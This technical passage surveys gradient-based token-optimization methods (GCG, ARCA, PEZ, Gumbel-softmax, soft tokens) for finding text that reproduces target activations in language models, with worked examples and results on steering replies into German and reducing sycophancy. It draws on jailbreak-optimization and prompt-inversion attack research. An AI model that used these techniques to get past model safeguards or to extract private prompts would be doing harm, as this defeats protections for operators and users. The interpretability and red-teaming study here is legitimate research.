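A GCG candidate could also change two random positions instead of one, but the search would then test a much smaller share of the possible candidates. A 20-token text has 190 pairs of positions. With 256 shortlisted tokens at each position, there are 190 × 256² ≈ 12.5 million double swaps, and a search width of 512 tests about one in 24,000 of them. Most double swaps would combine a useful swap with a harmful one, or two harmful ones.

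Starting with swaps that have already worked individually is more efficient. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) tests single swaps as GCG does, merges the best of them into candidates with several changes, tests those, and keeps the best. The second round of tests rejects combinations whose parts interfere with each other. But merging mainly saves steps, and it can't find a pair like (3, −2), where each swap looks bad on its own.

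Finding such pairs requires testing combinations without first discarding their parts. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) did this for text classifiers by using the gradient to choose several words, then testing every combination of their permitted paraphrases and keeping the best. Three words with ten paraphrases each give 1,000 combinations, which a computer can test easily. Three positions with 256 shortlisted tokens each give about 16.8 million, so the method is practical only when each position has few options.

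ARCA changes one token at a time, updating each position in turn. One pass over a 20-token text tests 640 candidates and can change all 20 tokens, whereas a GCG step tests 512 candidates and changes one token. However, the ARCA pass needs 640 gradients, while the GCG step needs only one. ARCA can also miss changes that only work together, because each update holds the other tokens fixed.

Inserting or deleting a token shifts every later token by one position. This can help when the text already contains the right phrase in the wrong place, because a search limited to swaps would have to rebuild the phrase token by token. Cardoso and colleagues tested an extended version of Thompson and colleagues' algorithm in which insertions and deletions each had a probability of 15% and the text could vary in length between 8 and 15 tokens.

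The largest change is to rewrite the whole text. Akar stopped the search for a shared German suffix halfway through, after 125 steps, asked GPT-5.5 to turn the suffix into coherent text of the same length, and continued the search from there. On new prompts, the share of German answers from Gemma 2 2B rose from 73% to 97%, even though the final distance to the target states was about the same as without the rewrite.

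## Choosing the activation to aim at

GCG and similar methods work with any loss that has a gradient, so the experimenter has to decide which internal values to match and how to measure the match. A stricter objective excludes more texts that are unrelated to what the experimenter had in mind, but it is harder to optimize.

### What each objective leaves free

In the table, h is the hidden state that a text produces at one layer and position, v is a unit vector, and r is a recorded or steered hidden state.

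| Objective | Loss to minimize | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron or latent | −a(x) | All the other neurons or latents |
| Projection onto v | −v · h | Everything at right angles to v |
| Cosine similarity with v | −(v · h) / ‖h‖ | The length of h, and which way the rest of it points |
| Squared distance to r | ‖h − r‖² | Nothing at this layer and position |
| Sum over layers ℓ and positions p | Σ ‖h(ℓ, p) − r(ℓ, p)‖² | Layers and positions outside the sum |

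The first three losses push a number as high as possible. To aim for a particular value c instead, the experimenter replaces −v · h with (v · h − c)². This constrains only the projection v · h. In the smallest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 entries, two texts with the same projection can still differ in the other 767 dimensions.

The choice matters. For example, if v is (1, 0) and the target r is (3, 4), the projection of r onto v is 3, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.6.

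| Hidden state | Projection onto v (target 3) | Cosine with v (target 0.6) | Squared distance to r (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 3 | 0.6 | 64 |
| (6, 8) | 6 | 0.6 | 25 |
| (2.5, 4) | 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The state (3, −4) matches perfectly on the first two measures, although its second entry has the wrong sign. The state (2.5, 4) misses both of those targets but is by far the closest to r.

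The middle row also shows a weakness of the plain projection. Doubling a hidden state h doubles its projection onto every direction, so a search that maximizes v · h may find text that makes h longer without turning it towards v. Thompson and colleagues avoided this by normalizing the residual stream before taking the projection. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) divides the projection by the length of h, which for a fixed v ranks texts exactly as cosine similarity does.

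Ignoring the hidden state's length is reasonable in a transformer because layer normalization rescales the state before each attention or MLP step. Length still has some effect, since each step adds its output to the unscaled residual stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. To reproduce a recorded state r, an experimenter can use the cosine with r itself, which leaves only the length free and is much stricter than the cosine with a single direction v.

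Squared distance is the strictest choice at a given layer and position, and summing it over several layers or positions is stricter still. But if hidden states at one layer are typically three times as long as at another, the same relative error there adds nine times as much to the loss, so the search will mostly reduce the error at that layer. Dividing each term by the typical squared length at its layer would give equal relative errors equal weight.

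Adding later layers to the sum can be useful when the loss covers only a few positions. Even if the text matches the target at those positions in the earliest layer, attention can bring in different information from the other positions, so the later layers may differ from their targets. If the text matched at every position of the earliest layer, the extra layers would be redundant, since each layer computes its states from the one before.

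### Latents that are switched off

The activation of a sparse autoencoder latent, f(w · h + b), is zero on most text. In the simplest autoencoders, f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If w · h + b is −3 for the starting text, a swap that raises it to −1 and a swap that lowers it to −6 both leave the activation at zero. The slope of the ReLU is also zero for negative inputs, so the first-order estimate is zero for all million possible swaps, and the gradient shortlist is arbitrary. Testing the swaps with forward passes doesn't help either, because nearly all of them give an activation of zero. The search therefore has no guidance until it happens to try a swap that turns the latent on.

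The remedy is to maximize the value before the activation function, w · h + b. This value has a useful slope everywhere, and a swap that raises it from −3 to −1 counts as progress. The best text stays the same, provided that some text activates the latent, because the ReLU preserves the order of positive values. Leaving out the offset b doesn't change the best text either, since b is the same for every text.

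*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) maximized a dot product with the residual stream in this way, without the autoencoder's bias. It took the direction from the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns latents back into a hidden state, whereas w comes from the encoder. The two directions are usually similar but not identical, so a text that maximizes the dot product with one need not maximize it with the other.

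Some autoencoders use activation functions that switch latents off more aggressively. One kind requires the pre-activation, w · h + b, to pass a learned threshold above zero. Another keeps only the k largest latents at each position, so a latent with a high pre-activation can still be off because others are higher. Maximizing the pre-activation gives the search a gradient in both cases, but the experimenter should check at the end that the latent is active.

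Early progress can also be misleading. As Cardoso and colleagues point out, the directions of different latents overlap, so text about something unrelated may raise w · h + b slightly. A search that raises this value from −3 to −1 may have found part of the pattern, or only unrelated text that interferes in this way.

Ordinary neurons have a subtler version of the problem. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth function that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is lowest at an input of about −0.75. A token swap that raises a neuron's input from −2 to −1 brings the neuron closer to switching on, but lowers its activation from −0.05 to −0.16. A search that maximizes the activation would reject that swap, while one that maximizes the input would accept it.

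### Several latents, several positions

An experimenter may want text that activates two latents at once. Adding their activations is the obvious objective, but it gives a text with activations of 10 and 0 the same score as one with 5 and 5, so the search can ignore the harder latent. Shabalin and colleagues tried sums, minimums and maximums before settling on

(ReLU(a + c)^0.1 + ReLU(b + c)^0.1)^10,

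where a and b are the two activations and c is a fixed offset. Ignoring the offset, activations of 10 and 0 score 10, 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and 5 and 5 score 5,120. The offset lets a latent that is slightly below zero receive a gradient, and the ReLU prevents one very negative value from ruling out an otherwise good text.

They used this to combine a GPT-2 latent for the legalization of drugs with one for Wonder Woman. The search could raise both on the same token only when the fluency penalty was very weak, and even then neither reached its usual maximum. The best they found in a few minutes of trying by hand was "Wonder-weed", which activated the two latents on neighboring tokens rather than the same one.

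Cardoso and colleagues found that two latents may be impossible to activate strongly at the same position if each responds to a narrow set of tokens. They had more success pairing a narrow latent with one that responds to a broad topic. They also combined two broad latents, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and the search found a text containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

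Another way to combine latents is to build a single direction from them. Saini and colleagues looked for prompts that would reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. They measured how much each latent's average activation differed between sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples, then added up the encoder directions of the 20 latents with the largest differences, each multiplied by its latent's difference. They compared this direction with the ordinary one, the difference between the average hidden states on the two sets of examples. Across three unwanted behaviors and three models, the two directions led to about equally effective prompts. The average error rate was 62.4% with no added prompt, 46.4% with the direction built from latents, and 45.8% with the ordinary one.

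The objective must also specify where in the text to read the activation. Cardoso and colleagues read latents at the last position, which suits a latent that is active on a single token. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested searches on 205 latents, ranging from local ones, active on single tokens, to global ones, active across a whole paragraph, such as a latent for French text. It used the average activation over all tokens as the objective, which suits global latents. For a local latent, the average can favor repetition. A ten-token text with an activation of 20 on one token and zero on the rest averages 2, while ten copies of a word that each reach 5 average 5. The maximum over positions would favor the first text, but then only the position with the highest activation supplies a gradient.

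### Matching a steered state

The most detailed comparison of objectives comes from Akar's thesis, which uses a method called ActGCG to search for suffixes that make a model answer in German.

Akar built a difference-of-means vector for each of four layers, mostly in the middle and later parts of the model (layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B). Akar computed the vectors from hidden states at the second-to-last token of each answer, contrasting German and English versions of questions and answers from Dolly, a public instruction dataset.

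To turn the vectors into a target for a particular English prompt, Akar ran the plain prompt and, at each of the four layers, added α times that layer's vector at the fixed formatting tokens, or template tokens, between the user's message and the reply. The resulting states were the target, and the loss for a suffix s was

L(s) = Σ over layers ℓ, Σ over template positions p, ‖a(ℓ, p) − t(ℓ, p)‖²,

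where a is the state that the prompt with suffix s produces and t is the target. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers in each hidden state, so with five template positions, for example, the loss compares 46,080 numbers. The suffix had 20 tokens to match them with.

Reading the template tokens has two advantages. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so the target never depends on the wording of a reply. They also come immediately before the reply, where the model's state has the most influence on how the reply begins.

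The 250-step searches used a search width of 512, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and α = 2. Akar counted the German replies to the 30 test prompts with a language-detection program, excluding repetitive ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the choice of target made a large difference:

| Method | German replies out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steered states, squared distance | 26 | 86.7% |
| Cosine with the steering vector, at the template tokens | 16 | 53.3% |
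| Cosine with the steering vector, at one token | 12 | 40.0% |
| A fixed German opening for the reply | 11 | 36.7% |
| No suffix, steering vector added directly | 27 | 90.0% |

The cosine objective comes from SSR, an earlier method. It sets a desired cosine c(ℓ) for each layer and minimizes the sum of (c(ℓ) − cos(h(ℓ), v(ℓ)))² over the layers. SSR originally used the activation at a single token, and using all the template tokens instead gave four more German replies. The difference between that version and the squared distance was another ten German replies.

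Akar concludes that the cosine objective is weaker, but the two losses differ in their targets as well as in how they measure distance. SSR specifies only the angle between the hidden state and the steering vector, while ActGCG specifies the whole steered state, including everything the model had computed about the user's question. Keeping the rest of the state close to normal may help the model reply coherently, and Akar counted repetitive replies as failures. A search that used cosine distance to the complete target state would show whether the distance measure or the target explains the weaker results.

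The samples are small, and most runs used a single random seed. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 95% for 26 successes out of 30, and about 36% to 70% for 16 out of 30. The gap between squared distance and the cosine is therefore probably real, but the gap between the two cosine versions could easily be due to chance. In another test, with α = 1, Akar ran Gemma at higher numerical precision and German replies rose from 16 to 21 out of 30, which Akar considered within the variation between seeds.

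#### Strength, placement and transfer

The strength α determines how far the target is from the model's natural state. Akar tried values from 0.4 to 5 on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 2 worked best. Raising α from 1 to 2 increased the share of German replies from 53.3% to 86.7% in Gemma and from 80.0% to 96.7% in Qwen. At α = 2, Llama 3.2 3B reached 100% and Qwen3-4B reached 96.7%. Across five seeds on Gemma, 2 also worked better than 1, 1.3 and 3. A weak target presumably leaves English as the more likely language, while a very strong one may be too far from any activation that text can produce.

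Placing the optimized tokens before the prompt worked less well. With the same target at the template tokens, prefixes in Gemma gave German replies 16.7% of the time at α = 1, 60.0% at α = 2 and 66.7% at α = 3. A prefix can also change the hidden states of the prompt's own tokens, which a suffix cannot, so Akar tried adding those positions to the target. This changed the rates to 23.3%, 33.3% and 30.0%. The extra positions lowered the rate at the two higher strengths, probably because the same 20 tokens had to fit many more numbers.

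Akar also tested whether a suffix optimized on one model would work on others, using the suffixes that had to serve 20 prompts at once:

| Optimized on | German replies there | Tested on | German replies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | Gemma 1.1 2B | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | Gemma 2 9B | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | Qwen3-4B | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | Llama 3.2 1B | 95% |

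Transfer was better to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones. Each of these figures comes from only 20 prompts, the same ones that Akar used in the optimization, so they don't measure transfer to new prompts on a new model. The rate for Gemma 2 9B can be higher than 5%, since a suffix that GPT-5.5 had rewritten partway through the search worked on that model every time.

Finally, Akar tried the reverse, turning suffixes back into steering vectors. For each of the 30 Gemma prompts, Akar subtracted the states at the template tokens without the suffix from the states with it. Adding the average of these 30 differences to every prompt gave German replies 66.7% of the time at strength 1 and 80.0% at strength 2. Using each prompt's own difference gave only 50.0% and 63.3%. Averaging probably removes the side effects of individual suffixes and keeps their shared push towards German.

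### Is the steering vector a ceiling?

Akar treats the 90% from adding the vector directly as an upper limit, reasoning that a suffix can only reproduce what the vector induces. Adding the vector is therefore a useful test to run before any search. If it doesn't change the model's behavior, a perfect match to the resulting states probably won't either.

It isn't a strict upper limit, however. The shared Gemma suffix that GPT-5.5 rewrote gave German replies on 97% of new prompts, and soft tokens, which need not correspond to any vocabulary token, also gave 97% at α = 1. A suffix can outperform the vector because it stays in the context, where every token of the reply can attend to it at every layer. The added vector changes only the template tokens.

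The recovered vectors support this explanation. If a suffix worked only through the states at the template tokens, adding its recorded effect back at strength 1 should work about as well as the suffix. Adding it back gave 50.0%, against 86.7% for the suffixes. The comparison is imperfect because a change at layer 10 already alters layers 14, 18 and 22 before their own differences are added. Still, it suggests that much of a suffix's effect bypasses the states the loss measures.

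### When a closer match does not bring the behavior

A lower loss is supposed to mean that the model is closer to behaving as if someone had steered it. There are several reasons why this can fail, and one follows directly from the formula. Suppose the natural state of a prompt is h, the target is h + 10v, and v has length one. A text that changes nothing has a loss of 10² = 100. Compare three others:

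| Movement along v | Movement at right angles to v | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4² + 8² = 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 8² + 4² = 80 |
| 10 | 11 | 0² + 11² = 121 |

The first two texts have the same loss, but the first moves the activation three times as far along v, the direction that matters. The last text has the full steering effect, yet its loss is worse than that of doing nothing. This can happen because squared distance weights all directions equally, although the behavior may depend on only a few of them. An experimenter can detect the mismatch by reporting movement along v separately from the rest of the error.

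Something similar may explain a result from Mishra and colleagues, who put up to 64 demonstrations of a steered behavior before a prompt and compared the hidden states with those of the steered model. With 32 to 64 demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began to show the behavior, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than with no demonstrations, and the distance grew as they added more. The demonstrations presumably changed much else about the hidden states and may have produced the behavior through a different mechanism.

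Mishra and colleagues also found the opposite case, in which the closest available text had no effect. They took steered states at every position of a prompt and, one position at a time, looked for the vocabulary token whose natural state was nearest. Even with strong steering, this usually returned the original prompt exactly, and the model replied to it as if unsteered. The steering vector moved the states away from the original text without bringing them nearer to any other token. Their search did not allow extra tokens, so it could not have found suffixes like Akar's.

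Akar's results show that the loss and the behavior can be only loosely related. The loss of the shared German suffix fell mostly in the first 100 steps. The GPT-5.5 rewrite helped but didn't change the final loss much. ActGCG reproduced the thesis's second behavior less fully than German, although the loss fell about as far for both.

A text can also satisfy an objective in an unintended way. In some of the sycophancy questions that Saini and colleagues used, the sycophantic answer was usually labeled "(A)". Several of the optimized prompts contained a stray "b", which made the model more likely to choose the other answer regardless of its content. Measured sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72% to 50%, which is also the rate that random guessing would give.

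Two of their control experiments show that the activation target mattered. When they replaced the sycophancy direction with a random one, the resulting prompts left sycophancy in Llama at 74%, so adding just any optimized prompt wasn't enough. Optimizing the model's answers directly lowered it to 56%, which was still higher than with the activation target. In Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy was also lower with the activation target (51%) than with the output target (74%), but in Gemma 3 4B it was higher (63% compared with 59%). An activation target is therefore not always better than an output target, even when the direction is meaningful.

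### Choosing a layer

The first-order estimate is less prone to error for a target in an early layer, because fewer nonlinear operations separate the target from the embeddings. But activations in early layers combine little information from different tokens. Thompson and colleagues examined a neuron in layer 3 of Pythia-12B that depended almost entirely on the last few tokens of the text. A search aimed at such a layer may match the target by finding the right final words without recovering the text's meaning.

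Saini and colleagues found early layers ineffective for controlling behavior, and thought these layers lacked abstract enough information. The final layers also worked poorly, often because the model already favored a particular answer too strongly to override. They chose layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. Akar's four layers cover a similar range but begin earlier.

The layers that best control behavior may not be the easiest to search. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and searched for text with a large projection onto each direction. They measured success by how many standard deviations the projection was above the average for random token sequences. The search did well at all seven layers, but least well in the middle of the model.

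Cardoso and colleagues found a different pattern with autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B. They scored each search by dividing the activation it reached by the highest activation in a large dataset. GCG scored best among the older methods in the early layers but did less well in later ones. In the last layers, it scored slightly below a beam search that builds text from the model's own predictions without using gradients. The results may differ because one study used random directions and the other used latents, or because the studies used different baselines. Random token sequences are a weak baseline at any layer, but the top-activating passages in a dataset are hard to match if late latents respond to specific, meaningful patterns that GCG seldom produces.

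Since neither result gives a general rule, the layer has to be chosen for each model and target. When the target is a steered state, adding the vector directly at several candidate layers shows where it can produce the behavior, and this takes only a few ordinary runs of the model. Short searches at those layers can then show where text comes closest to the target activation. Akar chose layers and positions by comparing the success of several combinations. This is sensible, but the final success rate should then be measured on prompts that were not used to make the choice.

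## Optimizing continuous vectors and converting them to tokens

GCG and ARCA use gradients only to suggest token swaps, and every text they test consists of real tokens. Another approach represents each position as a continuous vector during the search, optimizes these vectors by gradient descent, and converts them to tokens at the end. Each step can change every position at once and needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the final conversion to tokens is difficult.

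### Free soft tokens

The simplest version optimizes the input vectors, called soft tokens, directly. Twenty soft tokens for GPT-2 contain 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers. An optimizer such as Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number, can adjust them freely. Projection then replaces each soft token with the vocabulary token whose embedding is nearest.

Akar used soft tokens to test how much the vocabulary limits a search for text that imitates a steering vector. The target was the same as in the German experiments, but 20 soft tokens, optimized with Adam for 150 steps, replaced the suffix. The table gives the share of the 30 prompts that the model answered in German at each steering strength α.

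| Model | α | Discrete suffix | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

The largest gain was in Gemma at α = 1, where German answers rose from 16 to 29 out of 30. At α = 2, Gemma gained only two answers, and in Qwen the soft tokens did worse than real tokens because the model often returned nothing. Akar suspects such a strong vector pushed the activations to extreme values that the model could not turn into text. The discrete suffixes had the same target but matched it less closely, which may have prevented this failure.

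Akar then projected each soft token to the vocabulary token with the highest cosine similarity. The resulting suffixes produced no German answers.

### Why projection loses the solution

For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings 0 and 1, and the hidden state is the sum of the embeddings at two positions. The target is 0.8, and the loss is the squared error. On a graph with one axis per position, the four possible texts are the corners of a square. Any two numbers that add up to 0.8 give zero loss, so the soft solutions form a line across the square.

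Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both numbers equally and stops on that line at (0.4, 0.4).

| Point | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4), soft | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0.04 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.44 |

The nearest corner to (0.4, 0.4) is (0, 0), so projection returns the starting text and undoes all the progress. That corner is 0.57 away, while the largest possible distance to the nearest corner is 0.71, at the center of the square. Both positions round down by 0.4, so the errors add up and leave the sum 0.8 too low. Rounding one position up and the other down would nearly cancel the errors, but nearest-token projection handles each position separately.

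The rounding error grows with the number of positions. With 20 positions and a target of 8, every soft token would again settle at 0.4 and round to 0, even though any text with eight 1s matches the target exactly. In a transformer, the errors also interact through attention and the nonlinear layers, which makes their combined effect harder to predict.

In practice, soft tokens end up far from the vocabulary embeddings. Poerner and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 between their optimized vectors and the closest word embeddings. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found that soft tokens grew to have larger norms than real embeddings and projected to the wrong tokens. They added a penalty that keeps the soft tokens statistically similar to the embedding matrix. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large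 Language Models* (2025) also adds a constraint based on the embedding matrix, which removes most of the poor solutions far from the original embeddings.

Both studies tried to recover a prompt from recorded hidden states, so a real text with zero loss had to exist. For deeper layers, Dong and colleagues built each soft token from a set of base vectors for the embedding space, which left fewer numbers to optimize. They recovered most of a 4,112-token prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using the hidden states at every position.

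A soft token can also land close to the right token but closer to a wrong one. Słowikowski and Majewski found that this could happen even when the optimized vector reproduced the recorded state, usually when the right token was a common word such as "the" or "and", whose embedding has many close neighbors. Running the model on the chosen token reveals the error because the loss jumps.

A steered hidden state is a harder target for this approach because no text matches it exactly and nothing draws the soft tokens towards real ones. Many different sets of soft tokens may also match it equally well. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) observed that different random starts led to different soft prompts for the same task, and that their nearest tokens seemed irrelevant to the task. It proposed that for any chosen text, some soft prompt projects to that text and still performs the task almost as well as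 the best soft prompt. If so, a soft prompt for classifying film reviews could project to a line from a recipe, which would not help explain how the prompt works.

### Blending tokens with Gumbel-softmax

One way to keep a search closer to the vocabulary is to optimize a blend of tokens at each position. Every vocabulary token w gets an adjustable score z_w, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

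p_w = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_u), summing over all vocabulary tokens u.

The model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by probability, Σ p_w e_w. If one token has a probability of 1, the average equals that token's ordinary embedding. At the end, the search keeps the most probable token at each position.

However, a plain blend can remain a mix of tokens. In the two-token example, 60% of the first token and 40% of the second gives exactly 0.4, so the search can stop at the same useless solution.

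Gumbel-softmax discourages this by adding random noise and a temperature τ. It replaces p_w with

p̃_w = softmax[(log p_w + g_w) / τ], where g_w = −log(−log u_w)

and u_w is a random number between 0 and 1. With this particular noise, the token with the highest noisy score is a random draw from the original probabilities. A low temperature gives that token nearly all the weight. Without the noise, a temperature of 0.1 would turn probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. With it, the three tokens come out on top in 50%, 30% and 20% of draws.

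At a low temperature, the search therefore minimizes the average loss over texts that are almost real. In the example, a 40% chance of the second token at each position gives an average loss of 0.48, although the blend has a loss of zero. Choosing (1, 0) with certainty lowers the average loss to 0.04, so minimizing it now favors a single token at each position. Searches usually start at a higher temperature, where the gradient helps compare many tokens, and lower it gradually.

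#### Poerner's experiment and the attempt on BERT

Poerner and colleagues tested this in 2018 on Imaginet, a small recurrent network trained on 566,435 image captions. One part of the network predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the scene. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, and for groups of neurons in an earlier layer, they compared optimized word sequences with the sequences from the captions that produced the highest activation.

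Free soft tokens, unconstrained blends and plain softmax blends all did poorly against this corpus search, but Gumbel-softmax beat it in both parts of the network and at both layers. For one neuron, the best caption fragment, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", had an activation of 48.4, while the optimized sequence "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.5. The misspelling "sandwhich" was in the network's vocabulary. For a neuron that predicts "race", corpus search found only horse racing, but the optimized words included both horses and motorcycles. The neuron responded to both kinds of racing, which the captions seldom mentioned together.

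The method was less reliable on BERT, a larger model that fills in blanks. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started each search from one of the ten most activating sentences in a corpus, but the activation often ended lower than it began. Even changing a single word did not always raise it.

To find out why, they tested every vocabulary token at one position. The best was "hands", but the search had given it a very low weight early on and could not raise that weight again as the temperature fell. By the end, the only remaining choices were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. Another neuron was highly active on "for" but much less so on the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so a gradient measured near those tokens may give little indication that "for" is worth trying.

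Bäuerle and Wexler had more success reconstructing a sentence from its activations. They recorded the activations of an entire layer for one sentence, then started from a random sentence of the same length and minimized the difference between its activations and the recorded ones. Early layers were the easiest to match. At some layers the search replaced words with related ones, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". A whole layer gives the search far more guidance than one neuron, which probably explains much of the improvement.

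#### Sampling real texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applied Gumbel-softmax to GPT-2, BERT and another transformer to look for small changes to a text that would make a classifier mislabel it. The method has a score for every vocabulary token at every position, or 1,005,140 scores for a 20-token text in GPT-2. Each original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all the others start at zero, giving the original an initial probability of about 76% or 98%.

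Guo and colleagues used the Adam optimizer to adjust the scores for 100 steps, with ten random blends per step. They then sampled up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities, stopping when the classifier mislabeled one. They needed several samples because some fail even when the relaxed loss is low. The method cut GPT-2's accuracy on a news-topic task from 94.8% to 6.6%.

The same procedure suits matching a target activation, because the search can draw many texts and keep the one with the lowest loss. In the two-token example, nearest-token projection always returns (0, 0), but 48% of the texts drawn from the 40% blends contain exactly one 1, which is optimal.

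#### Recent versions

Graham and colleagues describe Gumbel-softmax and soft prompts as partial successes on smaller language models. Later work has found settings in which blends of tokens do much better. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes a label for a feature instead of an input that activates it. A language model predicts which tokens in a text match the label, and gradient descent adjusts the label until the predictions agree with the feature's activations. In one run, the probability concentrated on "animal" after several hundred steps. Because the label is a single token, rounding errors can't interact across positions.

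In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used blends to recover whole prompts with a method called SODA. They matched the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, rather than a hidden state. They tested SODA on random sequences of one to ten tokens, mainly using TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly, compared with 24.6% for free soft tokens and 11.8% for GCG.

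Blending alone recovered 23.4% of the prompts, about the same as free soft tokens, so it was not the reason for the improvement. SODA also multiplies every score by 0.9 at each step, clears Adam's running averages every 50 steps, and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps. It omits Adam's standard correction to those averages. SODA recovered only 20.0% of the prompts without the decay, 44.2% without the resets, and 45.5% with the standard correction restored.

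The decay halves a token's lead in about seven steps unless the gradient keeps renewing it. A token that has fallen behind can then catch up, which may prevent the kind of early commitment that ruled out "hands" in BERT.

The optimizer may also explain why Dong and colleagues' softmax blends stalled on the deeper layers of Llama 3 8B and recovered none of the original tokens even at the first layer. SODA, by contrast, recovered 92% of five-token prompts through all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. But its prompts were much shorter and each had an exact solution, so it might not do as well on a steered state.

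### PEZ

Another idea is to project to real tokens after every gradient step. In the two-token example, the gradient at (0, 0) is −1.6 for each position, so a step size of 0.1 moves both numbers to 0.16. Projection returns them to 0, and the next step repeats the same move. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) warn in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that such searches can stall when the nearest tokens are far apart and the step size is badly tuned.

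Their algorithm, PEZ, keeps a continuous copy of the text so that small steps can accumulate:

1. Start the continuous copy at the embeddings of random tokens.
2. Project the copy to the nearest tokens.
3. Run the model on those real tokens and compute the gradient there.
4. Apply the gradient step to the continuous copy.
5. Return to step 2. At the end, output the projected tokens.

Wen and colleagues adapted PEZ from methods for training networks whose weights can take only a few values. PEZ always measures the loss on real text, so it can't lower the loss by using vectors that lie between tokens, as optimizing an unconstrained soft token can.

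In the example, both numbers in the continuous copy now rise through 0.16, 0.32 and 0.48 to 0.64, which projects to 1. Because they cross the midpoint together, the text changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the loss rises to 1.44. The gradient then pushes both numbers back down, and PEZ keeps alternating between these two texts without ever trying (1, 0). Real positions have different gradients and would rarely move exactly together. But PEZ can still change several tokens at once without first testing the combination. In this example, GCG would test (1, 0) and keep it.

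Wen and colleagues applied PEZ to a form of activation matching that they call prompt distillation. They took a long prompt for an image generator and searched for a shorter one whose encoded vector had a high cosine similarity to the original's. Prompts of only three or four tokens could produce images with much the same content.

PEZ brought less benefit in finding prompts for classifying film reviews with GPT-2 Large. Accuracy was 81% with a fixed template alone and 88% with a PEZ prompt. Two methods that project after every step did about as well as PEZ, and soft prompts reached 93%. PEZ prompts transferred better than those from the other two methods to some larger models. On OPT-6.7B, they gave about 72% accuracy, compared with 65% and 62%. In the prompt recovery test by Skapars and colleagues, PEZ recovered 14.1%, less than free soft tokens did.

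### What a soft optimum can still reveal

Soft tokens can represent any real text, so their lowest possible loss is never higher than that of text. Akar therefore uses them to estimate how well any suffix could meet the objective. The estimate is imperfect because Adam may not find the best soft solution, and it applies only to the loss, as Qwen's empty answers show.

A quick soft search can still help diagnose a failed discrete one. If soft tokens cannot reduce the loss from several different starts, the experimenter should probably change the layer, position or steering strength before running a wider GCG search. A low soft loss without the intended behavior suggests that the target is wrong. In Gemma at α = 1, soft tokens produced the behavior and GCG often didn't, so the target was good and the problem was either the restriction to vocabulary tokens or the search. The soft result can't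 distinguish between these, because there may be no text that works as well as the soft tokens.

Soft solutions also depend heavily on the exact setup. Wen and colleagues optimized soft prompts on CLIP and used them in an image generator with the same text encoder. On one dataset, the generated images had a similarity of 0.41 to the target images, compared with 0.70 for PEZ prompts.

Soft tokens can also help select real tokens to test. The method in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* uses them this way instead of simply accepting the nearest token. The version that Skapars and colleagues tested works from left to right and compares the actual losses of many nearby tokens at each position.

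Starting from (0.4, 0.4), this kind of search first compares 0 and 1 at the first position while keeping the second at 0.4. The losses are 0.16 and 0.36, so it chooses 0. At the second position, the losses are 0.64 for 0 and 0.04 for 1, so it chooses 1, which makes up for the rounding error at the first position and gives one of the two best texts. Akar tried only nearest-token projection, so this kind of search might have recovered some of the German behavior.

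## Keeping the optimized text readable

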